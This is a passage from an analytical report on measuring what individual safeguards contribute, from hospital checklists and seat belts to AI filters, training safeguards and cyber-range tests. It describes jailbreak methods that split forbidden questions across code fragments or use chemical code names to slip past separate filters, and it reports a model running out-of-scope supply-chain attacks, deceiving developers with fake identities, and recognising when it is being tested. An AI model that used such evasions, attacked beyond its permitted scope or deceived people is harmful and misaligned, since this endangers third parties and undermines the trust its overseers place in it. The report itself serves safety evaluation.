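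Neither study had a comparison group. The Ontario data are consistent with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, so checklists may still help, but a halving is very unlikely in hospitals like Ontario's. In an accompanying editorial, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that many Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. That may be true, but the same argument could explain away any safeguard's disappointing result unless someone has recorded how staff used it. A hospital deciding whether to require a checklist needs to know the effect of the requirement across all teams anyway, including those that tick the boxes without looking.

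A factorial trial can separate the effects of treatments given together by randomly assigning people to every combination of them, including none. The 1988 ISIS-2 trial did this with aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack. The table shows the percentage in each group who died of vascular causes within five weeks.

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
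|---|---|---|
| No streptokinase | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Streptokinase | 10.4% | 8.0% |

Aspirin's stand-alone value was 2.5 percentage points and its removal value was 2.4, so it helped almost as much with streptokinase as without. Streptokinase's values were 2.8 and 2.7. Because each drug's two values are so close, the choice of rule for dividing the credit hardly matters.

Testing two drugs in one trial takes fewer patients than testing them in separate trials, because every patient helps to test both. But it takes about four times as many patients to measure the interaction between the drugs as precisely as the average effect of one drug. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five practices, each either used or not, can be combined in 32 ways, and researchers who want to test fewer combinations usually have to assume that the more complicated interactions are negligible. That assumption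 is often reasonable for drugs that work in different ways, but it is a poor one for safeguards that stop the same threats.

Ethics rules out testing some combinations too, such as assigning patients to doctors with unwashed hands. But researchers can still test adding a precaution or relaxing one. A French trial by Timsit, Schwebel and colleagues (2009) did both, randomly assigning patients to combinations of two changes to their catheter dressings. Sponges soaked in chlorhexidine cut serious infections by more than half. Changing the dressing every seven days instead of every three did no detectable harm, so hospitals could relax that precaution.

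### Dividing 613,501 lives

Road safety researchers can rarely assign equipment to drivers at random, but they have many crashes to study. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The report divides that total among seat belts, air bags, door locks and other technologies.

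The calculation starts with recorded deaths and removes the technologies one at a time, from newest to oldest. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in a certain type of frontal crash, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Air bags cut deaths in these crashes by 25.3 per cent, so without them there would have been 381 / (1 − 0.253) = 510 deaths. Seat belts cut deaths by 42 per cent, so without belts as well there would have been 879. The steering columns cut deaths by 12.1 per cent, so without any of the three there would have been 1,000. The calculation therefore credits air bags with saving 129 lives, belts with 369 and steering columns with 121.

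Each percentage measures what a technology added to the ones before it, so no life is counted twice. NHTSA estimated the effect of air bags from cars that already had belts and the new steering columns, and the effect of belts from cars that had the columns but almost never had air bags. Estimating each technology's effect in isolation and adding the results would have counted some drivers several times.

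The total of 619 does not depend on the order, but the shares do. The table shows other ways to divide the credit, assuming each technology cuts deaths by the same percentage whatever else is in the car. The Shapley values are rounded.

| Rule | Steering column | Seat belts | Air bags | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest technology added first (Kahane) | 121 | 369 | 129 | 619 |
| Newest technology added first | 52 | 314 | 253 | 619 |
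| Shapley value | 85 | 346 | 189 | 619 |
| Removal value | 52 | 276 | 129 | 457 |

Air bags get almost twice as much credit if they are counted first, and steering columns get less than half as much if they are counted last. Kahane acknowledges that the chosen order favours older technologies, but defends it as intuitive and the only order that uses the measured percentages directly. Nobody can measure how well air bags work in cars with rigid steering columns, because manufacturers never sold cars with both. The other rows of the table therefore rest on an assumption that nobody can test with crash data.

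The choice changes the published figures. Kahane credits seat belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. The official figure is a removal value, meaning how many more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt and the vehicles had stayed the same. Kahane's is larger because he also removes the newer technologies. Someone deciding whether to keep enforcing belt laws should use the official figure.

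Kahane's method can also give an old safeguard more credit because someone invented a new one. In another example in the report, belts save 97 lives for every 100 recorded deaths. Once the model includes electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, the credit for belts rises to 116. The belts and the crashes are the same, but the model now credits belts with the lives they would have saved without stability control, when there would have been more crashes.

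A safeguard's effectiveness, the percentage of deaths it prevents, is different from its benefit, the number of lives it saves. Kahane reports that the effectiveness of belts, air bags and stability control has stayed quite stable. Yet all the technologies together saved 30,312 lives in 2007 and only 26,098 in 2011, although vehicles were getting safer, because people drove less, and particularly did less of the riskiest driving. A funder who judged the technologies by lives saved would have thought they were getting worse.

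Laws and public information are harder to credit than equipment. Technologies that complied with a federal standard already in force account for 547,938 of the lives saved, but the standards can't be credited with all of them, since manufacturers might have installed some of the equipment anyway. The number of lives saved each year grew fastest between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to more than 11,000, as states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Those lives are counted in the model as saved by the belts, which had been in the cars for years, rather than by the laws.

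NHTSA credits its crash-test programme, which publishes safety scores for new cars, only with improvements to cars without air bags. After adjusting for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, it found a 20 per cent lower risk of death in the improved cars. NHTSA could make this estimate because frontal protection changed little in other ways during the early 1980s, the agency knew how manufacturers had altered their cars to score better, and it could study head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers in such a collision face the same crash, so how carefully each was driving hardly affects which of them survives. The agency declined to claim any specific benefit for later programmes because it might have counted the effects of air bags and other equipment twice.

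The estimate counts survivors who cannot be identified. If belts prevent half the deaths in some type of crash and 100 belted people died in such crashes, the calculation adds another 100 who survived because of their belts. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith", though data from thousands of crashes support the percentage. The larger uncertainty is how people would have behaved without the technologies. Deaths might have climbed towards 61,000 a year, and Kahane thinks the public might then have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits. The figure of 613,501 does not account for any such response.

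### Measures that arrive in the same week

Car makers introduced their main safety technologies years apart, but in March 2020 European governments closed schools, banned events and ordered people to stay at home within days of each other. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effects of these measures in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They inferred earlier infections from deaths in 11 countries, and from those infections they inferred the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Their model allowed this number to change only when a government introduced a measure. They estimated that lockdowns cut transmission by 81 per cent, that no other measure had a clear effect, and that all the measures together averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May.

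The difficulty is easy to see with two measures. If a country closes schools and bans events on the same day, and the reproduction number falls from 3 to 0.9, then:

(1 − effect of closing schools) × (1 − effect of banning events) = 0.3

Closing schools might have cut transmission by 70 per cent and the ban by nothing, or the reverse, or each might have cut it by 45 per cent. More data from the same country will not distinguish between these possibilities, but data from a second country that only closed its schools would, if closing schools works equally well in both places. Introducing the measures a few days apart is not enough to separate their effects in practice, because deaths follow infections by several weeks and the delay varies from person to person.

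Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) made this criticism in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. Their best evidence was Sweden, where transmission fell without a lockdown. The model accounted for this by giving the last measure in each country an effect specific to that country, so a ban on public events appeared to work extremely well in Sweden and hardly at all elsewhere. Flaxman and colleagues defended the large effect of lockdowns in a published reply.

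A later reanalysis by Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) supports the critics on how to divide the credit. It compared the model with another from the same research group that used data on people's movements. The second model fitted the data better, and in it lockdowns had little or no benefit because transmission had usually fallen a long way before they began. But movement data include people who stayed at home because of an order as well as those who stayed at home out of fear, so crediting reduced movement can hide part of the order's effect. The safer conclusion is that the data were not enough to decide between the two explanations, rather than that lockdowns did nothing.

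Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, used data from 41 countries, which had combined and timed their measures in more varied ways. They estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people cut transmission by 42 per cent and that closing schools and universities cut it by 38 per cent. They estimated that adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures cut it by only 13 per cent, with an uncertainty range that included no effect. They reported that the broad ranking stayed the same under different assumptions, but they could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because nearly every country had closed both together.

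The 13 per cent and 81 per cent estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Brauner and colleagues estimated what a stay-at-home order adds once businesses are shut and gatherings banned, whereas a "lockdown" in the earlier study could include some of those closures. Both studies also credited government measures with some of the effect of voluntary changes people made at about the same time. The estimate of 3.1 million averted deaths assumes that, without the measures, nobody in Europe would have changed their behaviour as the hospitals filled. That is even less plausible than a public that tolerates 61,000 road deaths a year. The measures and voluntary changes together clearly prevented a great many deaths, but how much each contributed is much less certain.

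The effect of a measure also changed over time. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) found that closing schools appeared to contribute much less in Europe's second wave than in the first. By then schools had introduced precautions, so closing them prevented less transmission. A government using an estimate from the spring would have overestimated the effect of closing schools in the autumn, even though the estimate had been accurate when it was made.

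### Which of these designs would work for AI?

AI developers could use several of these designs against harms that happen every day, such as scams, spam and stolen accounts. A company adding a new filter could switch it on for randomly chosen groups of accounts, one group each month, and compare them with the groups still waiting. It could also track a harm the filter does not target, as the English researchers did with infections from outside intensive care. If both harms fall equally fast, the filter is probably not the reason. With two safeguards, such as a filter and a system that flags suspicious accounts, the company could assign accounts to all four combinations. Laboratory tests that switch AI safeguards on and off make the same comparisons using simulated attacks, but a trial on live accounts would show how real attackers behave.

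However, real attackers can move from protected targets to unprotected ones, which patients' infections mostly do not do. Suppose scammers make 1,000 successful attempts in each half of a company's accounts, and a filter then blocks half of those in the protected accounts. If the scammers repeat the 500 blocked attempts in the unprotected half, the company will see 500 scams in one half and 1,500 in the other. The filter appears to cut scams by two thirds, but the total is still 2,000. Waiting groups can instead make a measure look less effective than it is, if they improve because they know it is coming, as may have happened in England. Assigning whole countries or platforms instead of single accounts would reduce the movement of attacks between groups, but would leave far fewer groups to compare.

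The COVID-19 studies suggest an easy precaution, which is to avoid introducing all the safeguards at once. OpenAI had good reason to hurry when it strengthened several safeguards within weeks in the summer of 2026. When the potential harms are minor, though, a developer can often wait a month between safeguards.

None of these designs can measure protection against a catastrophe directly. To detect that a safeguard halves the rate of some event, a trial that meets the usual statistical standards needs about 75 events, roughly 50 in the unprotected group and 25 in the protected one. If an unprotected developer had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the unprotected group alone would need 5,000 years of operation in total across its developers. Nobody would permit such a trial, and it would fail anyway because a global catastrophe would also strike the group with the safeguard.

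Road safety gives developers a reason to be cautious about measuring a safeguard on small harms and assuming that it works equally well on large ones. Minor and fatal crashes have much more in common than a scam and a biological attack, yet head restraints and the high-mounted third brake light significantly reduced injuries or crashes while having little or no effect on deaths, so Kahane left them out of his model. Four-wheel antilock brakes on cars cut fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 13 per cent, but fatal crashes in which cars ran off the road rose by 9 per cent, and the overall effect on deaths was not significant.

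## What do tests of AI safeguards, singly and together, show?

Unlike road safety researchers, AI developers can switch a safeguard off, repeat exactly the same attacks and count how many more succeed. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation test. A complete test of n safeguards covers every combination of them, including none, so it needs 2ⁿ sets of runs.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacks succeed against an unprotected model, 200 succeed against filter A, 300 against filter B and 100 against both. A prevents 600 successes alone, B prevents 500, and the pair prevents 700. In the notation used earlier:

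Interaction = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B)

Here the interaction is −400, so the filters overlap. An interaction of zero means that the effects add, as those of aspirin and streptokinase nearly did. A positive interaction means that the safeguards reinforce each other, as a monitor and a response team do. Even filters that fail independently usually overlap in this sense, so a tester looking for shared weaknesses can multiply the failure rates instead. Filter A lets through 25 per cent of the 800 attacks and filter B lets through 37.5 per cent, so if they failed independently, 75 attacks would get past both. In fact 100 did, which suggests that some attacks are hard for both filters to stop.

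Developers can sometimes avoid testing every combination of safeguards. If the filters only classify conversations, developers can record every filter's output in one run and calculate the results for each combination afterwards. This doesn't work for changes to the model's training, because each version of the model gives different answers. It also doesn't work when attackers adapt, because people who face three filters will try different tricks from people who face one.

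### How many attacks are enough?

A strong set of safeguards may stop every attack in a test, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of N independent attacks all failing is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. N attacks without a success therefore give 95 per cent confidence that:

Failure rate < 3/N, approximately

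To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attacks, testers need 30,000 attacks without a failure. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten safeguards this way would take about 31 million attacks, although the weaker combinations would fail so often that a few hundred attacks would be enough to measure each one.

Measuring one layer's contribution can take even more data than setting a limit on the whole system's failure rate. The 75-event rule for trials implies that showing a new layer halves a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 would take about 250,000 attacks with the layer and another 250,000 without it. The attacks also have to be representative of those the system will face, because thirty thousand rewordings of one trick mostly test the system against that trick.

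### Adding filters to a trained model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two filters that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both filters are language models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway.

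The team took a random tenth of the prompts that hired attackers had written and ran them against four versions of the system. An attack counted as a success if the answer had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

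In this order, safety training gets credit for 2 percentage points, the input filter for 12 and the output filter for 1.5. The last figure is the output filter's removal value. It is small because few attacks got past the other safeguards, but the filter stopped three quarters of those that did. The published figures cover only four of the eight possible combinations of safeguards, so they do not show how much the filters overlap. The output filter might also have cut the rate from 14 to 2 per cent without the input filter, in which case the two would deserve equal credit.

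How useful each layer looks also depends on the attacks used to test it. In the first test, only 16 per cent of the attacks worked on a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. In a second test, of newer filters against chemical weapons, the team kept only attacks that worked on an unrestricted model. Safety training alone stopped 14 per cent of them, and training with both filters stopped over 95 per cent. Safety training therefore seems to do little against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It may do much more against someone who simply asks for help with a weapon, but neither test included such requests.

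A filter can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so its refusals of harmless requests matter too. The first version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The newer filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Refusals rose more noticeably for harmless questions about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues also offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, and none succeeded. One report looked like a success until the team found a fault in how it had connected the output filter, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the fault.

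### When one filter is better than two

Attackers later found ways to exploit the separation between the two filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how some scattered a forbidden question through computer code, so that the input filter received only harmless fragments. Others asked the model to use innocent code names for chemicals, which the output filter could not interpret without the request. The team replaced both filters with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

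| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost compared with the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

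A high-risk attack here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The cost savings are clear, but the improvements in security are less certain because testers found so few high-risk attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one could be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the rewards partway through. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but their version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent, so the new design does not seem to explain most of that drop.

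The final system starts with a probe, a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes very little compute. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The classifier's main job is to clear false alarms. It can't act as a backup for the probe, because attacks the probe doesn't flag never reach it. If Anthropic refused everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 5.5 per cent of traffic instead of 0.05 per cent, and probably stop a few more attacks. The two stages reinforce each other, since the classifier makes it practical to use a very sensitive probe. But an ablation test that counted only successful attacks might suggest that the classifier made the system worse.

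The team also ran a fairer test of whether different kinds of layer work better together. It compared several classifiers, alone and in pairs, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. The team set every option to refuse 0.1 per cent of a set of ordinary conversations, so no pair could win just by refusing more. The probe and a classifier that reads the text did much better together than either did alone. Pairing two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair cost more to run.

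Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier agreed less about which exchanges were suspicious than the two text classifiers did with each other. This is direct evidence for combining layers with different weaknesses. The result is slightly inflated because the team chose the classifiers' weights using the same exchanges on which it measured success, but equal weights did almost as well.

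### Safeguards inside the model

Filters that run on a company's servers cannot protect a model whose weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two safeguards built into the model itself. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The first safeguard removes documents related to biological threats before training. The stricter version removed about 8 per cent of documents, and filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The second, circuit-breaking, retrains a finished model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing.

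The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without each safeguard, and tested their knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They repeated this four-way comparison, which can reveal an interaction between the safeguards, for several types of attack.

| Attack | Data filtering only | Circuit-breaking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on the removed subject | Resists | Fails | Resists |
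| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Retrain the model, then supply the passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working even when researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in their input, and circuit-breaking prevented that.

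Each safeguard alone gives almost no protection against an attacker who can choose either of the first two attacks, because the attacker would supply a passage to the filtered model and retrain the circuit-broken one. The safeguards reinforce each other when used together, since neither attack then works by itself. But an attacker who combines both methods faces only some extra work. The retraining attacks in the study took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a serious attacker could easily afford. Circuit-breaking may also contribute less than the table suggests, because someone who can find the right passage can usually read it without an AI.

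O'Brien and colleagues also tested a third safeguard, training models on deliberately false biology in the hope of making the real facts harder to learn. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and retraining filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess answers better.

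Layered filters can be similarly vulnerable to combined attacks. Researchers at AISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, found that strong results against standard attacks did not hold against attacks that targeted each layer in turn.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with its cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking, switched off. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on simulated targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers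 and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

Without the classifiers, Astra's training failed to prevent these attacks in more than a quarter of runs, which shows how much could depend on the layers outside the model. That failure rate is also the upper limit on the classifiers' removal value in this setting, since they cannot prevent more attacks than succeed without them.

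However good the classifiers are, their removal value cannot exceed 29.2 percentage points for Astra, 6.3 for Sol and about zero for GPT-5.5. Finding the actual values would require matching runs with the classifiers on. For Astra, the removal value would be about 28 points if the model still succeeded in 1 per cent of those runs, but only about 4 if it succeeded in 25 per cent.

Multiplying 29.2 per cent by the classifiers' miss rate in some other test would not solve the problem, because an AI agent that is blocked may try another route, and a long attack includes steps that look innocent on their own, such as opening an account or submitting a harmless improvement to the code. The matching run would have to use the same simulations and let the agent respond to being blocked. It would still cover only unauthorised action by the model. OpenAI says its safeguards must also stop malicious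 people from using Astra, and the same classifiers might perform quite differently against those people.

Some of the rise from Sol to Astra may come from Astra being better at hacking, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the testers had also given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2 per cent is therefore the rate in one rather provocative situation, and does not show how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The samples may also be small. The published percentages would fit 48 runs per model, in which case GPT-5.5's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

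In December 2026 AISI published a test in which more of the protections were missing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with encrypted internal traffic, restricted administrator access and automated protection on its computers. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 completed runs, and Sol never did. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but even that rate would be a poor result for the defences that were switched on.

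The test shows much less about the protections that were missing. The models' own safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords were off, and no security team was watching for intruders. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Any one of the missing protections might have stopped every attack or none. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

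AISI could find out by adding the missing protections one at a time and in combination. Computing power would not be the main obstacle, since the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Including a human security team would cost much more. Cyber tests can also be dangerous, as AISI learned when agents in one test acted against real people and organisations.

### Do test prompts stand for real attacks?

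Developers often choose test prompts because earlier models failed on them, which makes a new model's improvement look larger than it is. If a teacher sets an exam from only the questions one student got wrong last year, another student will probably do better, even if both are equally good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts was designed to beat earlier models, and that those models' scores on it do not represent real traffic. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra simply learned the test. The scores also cover only the model, without the classifiers and other safeguards used with it in public.

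A low failure rate per attempt can also be misleading if attackers persist. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23 per cent for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and a 19 per cent chance against Astra. With 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would rise to 88 per cent. OpenAI's tests of longer conversations account for persistence by counting the model as safe only if it survives every attempt the attacker has the resources to make.

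Errors in grading can make safeguards look worse than they are. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading system, for example by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a standard four-option biology test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

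Getting past a safeguard may also make the model's answers less useful to an attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions using two of the jailbreaks that worked, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. The safeguards therefore helped even when they failed to block the attack. When an attacker needs help with many steps, success at each is unlikely to be independent, because a good universal jailbreak works on nearly all of them, which is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on finding one. If the steps were independent, an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten only 0.6 per cent of the time.

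The problem is harder when the model itself might be the attacker. Apollo Research, an independent group that tested Astra before its release, found that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. AISI named the same issue as the main limitation of its supply-chain test. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better than it otherwise would because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

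Some testers measure how long it takes to break a safeguard instead of how many attacks fail. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for earlier models and several hours for later ones, though they got past every system they tested. Time is a more relevant measure for a layer meant to slow attackers down, and measuring it doesn't require a representative set of prompts, but the result depends on who is attacking. In 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-classifier system, paid participants in a bounty programme never found one jailbreak that answered all eight questions in nearly full detail. If those attempts had been independent and representative, the 3/N rule would put the chance of finding one below about 1 in 190,000 per attempt. Experts outside the programme, working hard and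 using automated tools, found several.

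## Can risk models and safety cases put a number on one AI safeguard?

Tests show how often attacks get past a safeguard. The harm it prevents also depends on how many people attack, where else they could get help, and how much damage they do when they succeed. A risk model combines all of these in one calculation.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly don't put a number on what a safeguard contributes. A developer tests what a model can do and adds safeguards when the results cross a threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that such a threshold measures only a source of risk. A companion study of hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), adds that without measuring the risk, nobody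 can know how much the safeguards reduce it, or whether that is enough.

Developers' thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording three developers use for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on additional expected harm and OpenAI's are based on what the model can do, so a model could cross one of OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in version 3.0 of its policy. None of the three developers states in this wording how much risk a safeguard must remove.

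### Building a risk model

SaferAI's method starts with scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The cyber study has nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several necessary steps, such as getting into the network and running malicious code there. In the model, the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before.

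The researchers first estimate a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. They then link the risk model to two benchmarks: Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. Experts imagine an AI that can solve a particular task and all the easier ones, and estimate how much each factor in the formula would change. For each factor they name the figure they think most likely, add an upper and a lower bound, and state how sure they are that the right answer falls between the two. After discussing their reasons, they estimate again, following a version of the Delphi method, which collects expert judgements over several rounds.

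The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, which shows which quantities depend on which others and gives each a probability distribution. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible totals instead of a single figure. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the range includes the possibility that the pessimist is right about every factor.

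The table shows the calculation with invented figures for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 41% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 22% |
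| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 | 100% |

Murray and colleagues calculated each factor's share in their real scenarios as a Shapley value on a logarithmic scale. Because the model multiplies its factors together, these values equal the logarithmic shares described earlier. No single factor drove the rise in damage across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

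### How good were the estimates?

With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. But human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts.

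In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiplied, so in places the human experts expected a rise in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human experts also made some odd judgements, such as one estimate of the number of attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline.

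Damage appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average by leaving out some of the worst cases. Part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how the model produced its ranges.

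Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities. Even using them for that requires care as long as most of the comparisons between scenarios depend on simulated experts.

### Adding safeguards to the model

The study's shares divide up the help that AI gives attackers, so they do not measure what any safeguard contributes. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because jailbreaks still worked on leading models. They suggest that a later version could include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

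In the ransomware example, AI adds $34 million a year to the expected damage. The access factor should apply only to that amount, because blocked attackers can still attack without AI. Suppose refusal training still lets 60 per cent of attackers get the help they want, and a filter behind it halves that to 30 per cent. AI then adds $20.4 million without the filter and $10.2 million with it, so the filter's removal value is $10.2 million a year. If half the blocked attackers could get equally good help from another company's model, the removal value would fall to $5.1 million.

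Other safeguards would change other parts of the formula. Arrests reduce the number of attackers, account bans reduce their attempts, software patches make particular steps harder, and backups limit the damage. An analyst could remove any of them from the calculation by restoring the old value of the factor it changes and computing the risk again. This is difficult because some safeguards change several factors at once, and a blocked attacker may try more often.

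Anterola and colleagues have built a coarser version of this. Their model multiplies the harm from AI by a number that depends on how the developer releases the AI. The number is 1 for a public online service, lower for access limited to approved users, and can be higher for published weights. It covers all the safeguards that come with a type of release, so a filter or an identity check gets no separate value. They acknowledge that their evidence is weakest for this part of the model, and that every value in it is their own starting assumption.

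The baseline is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, a safeguard that prevented 1 per cent of the cost would be worth between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The percentage could be right even if the dollar value were badly wrong. They concluded that there was too little evidence to set any numerical threshold for biological weapons.

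### Asking experts what safeguards are worth

A quicker approach is to ask experts for the risk with and without some safeguards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study in which 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk over the five years to 2030. Organisations and governments continue what they already do in one scenario, and in the other they also make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

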